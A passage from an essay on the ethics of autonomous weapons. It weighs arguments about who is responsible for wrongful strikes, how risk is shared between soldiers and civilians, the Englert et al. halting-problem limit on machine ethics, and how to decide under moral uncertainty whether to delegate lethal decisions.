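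Sparrow objects more to some machines that select targets than to others. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says it is hard to get too worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor. He also doubts that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous, because people had already made most of the choices.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

In 2007 Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argues that with the machine there is nobody to charge:

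1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to learn and to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon did something she had not ordered, as a disobedient soldier might.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
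5. So the army may not use the weapon.

A machine that could suffer would not solve the problem, because its life would matter too, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve little.

Simpson and Müller reject the second and third premises. They point to the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. The children had some choice in what they did, but this does not excuse Joseph Kony, the leader who armed them. Handing a deadly weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, and so is handing the decision to an incompetent machine.

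Simpson and Müller would divide the blame as engineers do when a bridge collapses. The driver is at fault if he took a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, and the builder is at fault if he put too much sand in the concrete. Similarly, a commander is to blame for using a weapon outside its approved conditions, a manufacturer for building it badly, and a government for failing to regulate it. Some deaths would be nobody's fault, because no one could reasonably have made the weapon more reliable. Simpson and Müller think that is acceptable if the required standard was high enough.

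A single death often could not show whether a weapon met the standard. The same problem arises with a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient can't show whether the drug exceeds that limit, so regulators need figures for everyone who took it. Investigators of a wrongful strike would likewise need records from the whole fleet, which armies rarely publish.

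Riesen thinks it is good that the blame would move from young soldiers to companies, governments and senior officers. He also thinks that sharing blame makes it less bad, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain than for one person to feel 100. He says that spreading the blame might make a human drone pilot careless but cannot affect how a machine behaves. He overlooks the people who design, test and launch the machine, who may all be less careful if each expects only a small share of the blame.

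The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks that this way of assigning blame misses what responsibility is. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return. She argues that being responsible means answering to the people your actions affect, and seeing them as humans rather than data points. She complains that work on "responsible AI" mostly deals with legal compliance, when "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly warns against confusing traceability with accountability. Even if there were a perfect log of the attack on Zaporizhzhia, the victims' families could still have no one who answered to them.

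A state could meet part of Schwarz's demand by naming an officer who must answer for each launch. But keeping a human in charge does not guarantee that person real control. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australian commanders must take responsibility for AI target recommendations that they cannot fully audit, and have ninety seconds to decide. An officer in that position can be punished for a mistake she had little chance of catching.

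### The risks people bear

To work out when a weapon redistributes risk fairly, Simpson and Müller develop an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Put a minority at greater risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
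| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before for the benefit of everyone else. The fourth leaves everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that a good autonomous weapon would be like the fourth policy. The army's own soldiers would face no danger, and civilians on the other side would face less than they do from human soldiers. Simpson and Müller require the risk to those civilians to be lower than with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows.

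The first condition depends on treating the danger from human soldiers as the starting point. Sparrow objects that negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants is not justified by the fact that other soldiers kill three. He is right about negligence, but the second condition already rules it out. It is harder to answer his other point, that civilians who prefer the drone to frightened troops have not freely consented to it, because the army has given them a choice between two dangers.

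Arkin expects machines to reduce the danger because they can take risks to be sure of a target. Riesen adds that losing a robot does no direct moral harm, so an army could demand greater certainty before it fires and use non-lethal force more often. He cites John Canning's idea of a machine that targets weapons instead of people. A nervous soldier might shoot a civilian who keeps a rifle for protection, but with such a machine the civilian would lose only the rifle.

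Riesen acknowledges that most of this is equally true of drones with human pilots. On his account, autonomy also means that fewer soldiers have to live with having killed someone. Strawser holds that states should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and Riesen extends this principle to guilt and psychological harm. He concludes that a state fighting a just war should use autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do. Sparing soldiers this harm is a real benefit, but a modest one when weighed against an objection about the lives of the people on the other side. A weapon that works without a radio link could also spare civilians in places where a piloted drone could not fly, if the alternative were artillery.

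Simpson and Müller admit that safer wars might become more frequent. If a weapon cut civilian deaths per war by a third but its owner fought twice as many wars, total deaths would rise by a third. Riesen replies that the same objection applies to any technology that protects soldiers, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons are different.

### A choice that no algorithm can always get right

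Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, prove that some moral tasks are impossible for any computer, however good its sensors or principles. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the complete code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train into a group of workers, and must otherwise let her go. The robot has all the information, nothing happens by chance, and one of the two choices is clearly right.

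The proof uses Alan Turing's *halting problem*, the task of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own code. D runs for ever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs for ever. When D runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts D will do. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

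Englert and colleagues then turn this into a problem for the guard. Take any program P with an input y, and write switch software that works like this:

1. It receives a string of signals of length n.
2. It runs P on y for n steps.
3. If P has stopped by then, it sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch in the safe position.

The software always finishes quickly, but some string of signals makes it deadly if and only if the program P eventually stops. A robot that could always tell safe software from deadly software would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

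In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software that drives convoys of cars. A drone must inspect the code and destroy a convoy only if its software is malicious, which no drone could judge correctly in every case.

The railway case is artificial, as Englert and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem concerns every possible program, and does not show that the drone would often fail on real ones. For any single program, one of two simple rules, "always release her" or "always hold her", gives the right answer, though the robot may be unable to determine which. Real computers also have limited memory, so a complete check is possible in principle, though far too slow to be practical. A cautious buyer could avoid the problem by accepting only software that comes with a proof of safety that a computer can check. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring such proofs for autonomous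 machines, although they would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons.

The robot's uncertainty is not moral either. It has an answer for what to do if the software is safe and another for what to do if it is not, but it lacks the information to tell which applies. Morality usually requires people only to take reasonable care about such facts, not to be right every time.

Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. If a computer could in principle carry out human thinking, people have the same limit. If it could not, someone would still have to show that people can check every possible program, and in practice programmers miss errors even in short ones. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a human guard. Englert and colleagues also raise a more practical worry, that a government could cite the theorem to excuse a massacre as a "provably" unavoidable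 malfunction.

### Deciding whether to delegate

An official could find the dignity objection unconvincing and still think there is a 20% chance that it is right. The methods for moral uncertainty can be applied to this decision too, though it is a choice about whether to use a weapon at all and not about a single strike. Let *q* be the credence that killing by machine is a grave wrong in itself, and *w* how bad each such killing would then be, counting one civilian death as 1. If machines will kill *n* people and are expected to spare *s* civilians whom human soldiers would have killed, expected choiceworthiness favours the machines when

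s > q × w × n

If, for illustration, q = 0.2, w = 0.5 and n = 100, the machines must spare more than 10 civilians. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would spare 20, and a 40% chance that they would kill 15 more than soldiers would. They would spare 6 on average (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 15), so the official should refuse them. If trials raised the first chance to 90%, the average would be 16.5, and she should accept.

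Better tests can improve the estimate of *s*, but no test can measure *w*. If each killing by machine were as bad as a civilian death, the machines would have to spare more than 20 civilians, and the official would refuse them even after the successful trials. This is again the problem of the missing common scale. Following the favourite theory avoids this problem by ignoring the 20% chance, which seems reckless when the possible wrong is so serious.

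If the army is going to fight anyway, refusing to use the machines means that its own soldiers will kill civilians instead. The official is then choosing between two ways of killing people, and one may kill more innocent people than the other, so refusing is not automatically the safe choice. People often think it worse to kill than to fail to save, which normally favours restraint, but this is a stronger reason to refuse the machines if refusing means that the attack does not happen.

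Counting the objections can also overstate their combined strength. If the official gave the arguments from reasons, dignity and responsibility a 10% chance each, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³). But all three depend partly on the idea that only a person can properly decide to kill, and all three would be weaker if that idea were wrong. The chance that at least one is right should therefore be lower than 27%.

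As with the convoy, a middle option may do reasonably well on every view. An interceptor that destroys only unmanned missiles kills nobody directly, so *n* is close to zero and even a small benefit justifies it. Ramos thinks that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. Zając's main example is an unmanned fighter in airspace closed to civilian traffic. It would still kill enemy pilots, so the dignity objection applies, but the danger to civilians would be small. In a city, a machine that warns soldiers or blocks their strikes could save some of the same civilians without deciding to kill anyone.

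Waiting also has some value, because an army that holds off can adopt the weapons later. Simpson and Müller observe that people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up something they already have. But if the weapons really are better at sparing civilians, more civilians will die during the delay, and an enemy may adopt them first.

### Who has to prove what?

Zając argues that defenders of autonomous weapons must show that the weapons can obey the laws of war, but that the proof they need depends on their claim. They can refute the claim that no such weapon could ever obey those laws with one plausible example, and he thinks the fighter in closed airspace is enough. Justifying the deployment of a particular design requires rigorous tests in realistic conditions.

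For every other objection, he puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and countries such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea face real threats, so anyone who asks them to give up a powerful weapon must offer reasons as widely accepted as the right to self-defence. He thinks that the argument from dignity fails, and that the worry that autonomous weapons could threaten nuclear forces comes closest to meeting this standard but would justify banning only some autonomous weapons.

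Zając asks too much of the critics. An objection with a 20% chance of being right should count for something even if most people reject it, just as a 20% chance of a bridge collapsing matters to people who expect it to stand. He is also more lenient with supporters of the weapons, since he assumes that the weapons will bring a large military advantage. If both sides in a conflict acquire them, their citizens may end up no safer. A government's duty to its own people also does not by itself entitle it to put foreign civilians in more danger.

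Schwarz wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, before they ask how to make a weapon legally compliant. Armies would then have to defend the whole programme, not only each design. This demand is fair but difficult to meet or refute, because nobody can observe the next twenty years both with and without the programme.

A simpler principle is that anyone who wants to impose a new danger on people without their consent should have to show that it is justified. Simpson and Müller apply a version of this when they say that governments, acting on behalf of people who never consented to the risk, must license these weapons only after thorough testing. Zając agrees about the testing and suspects many designs that rely on machine learning will fail it.
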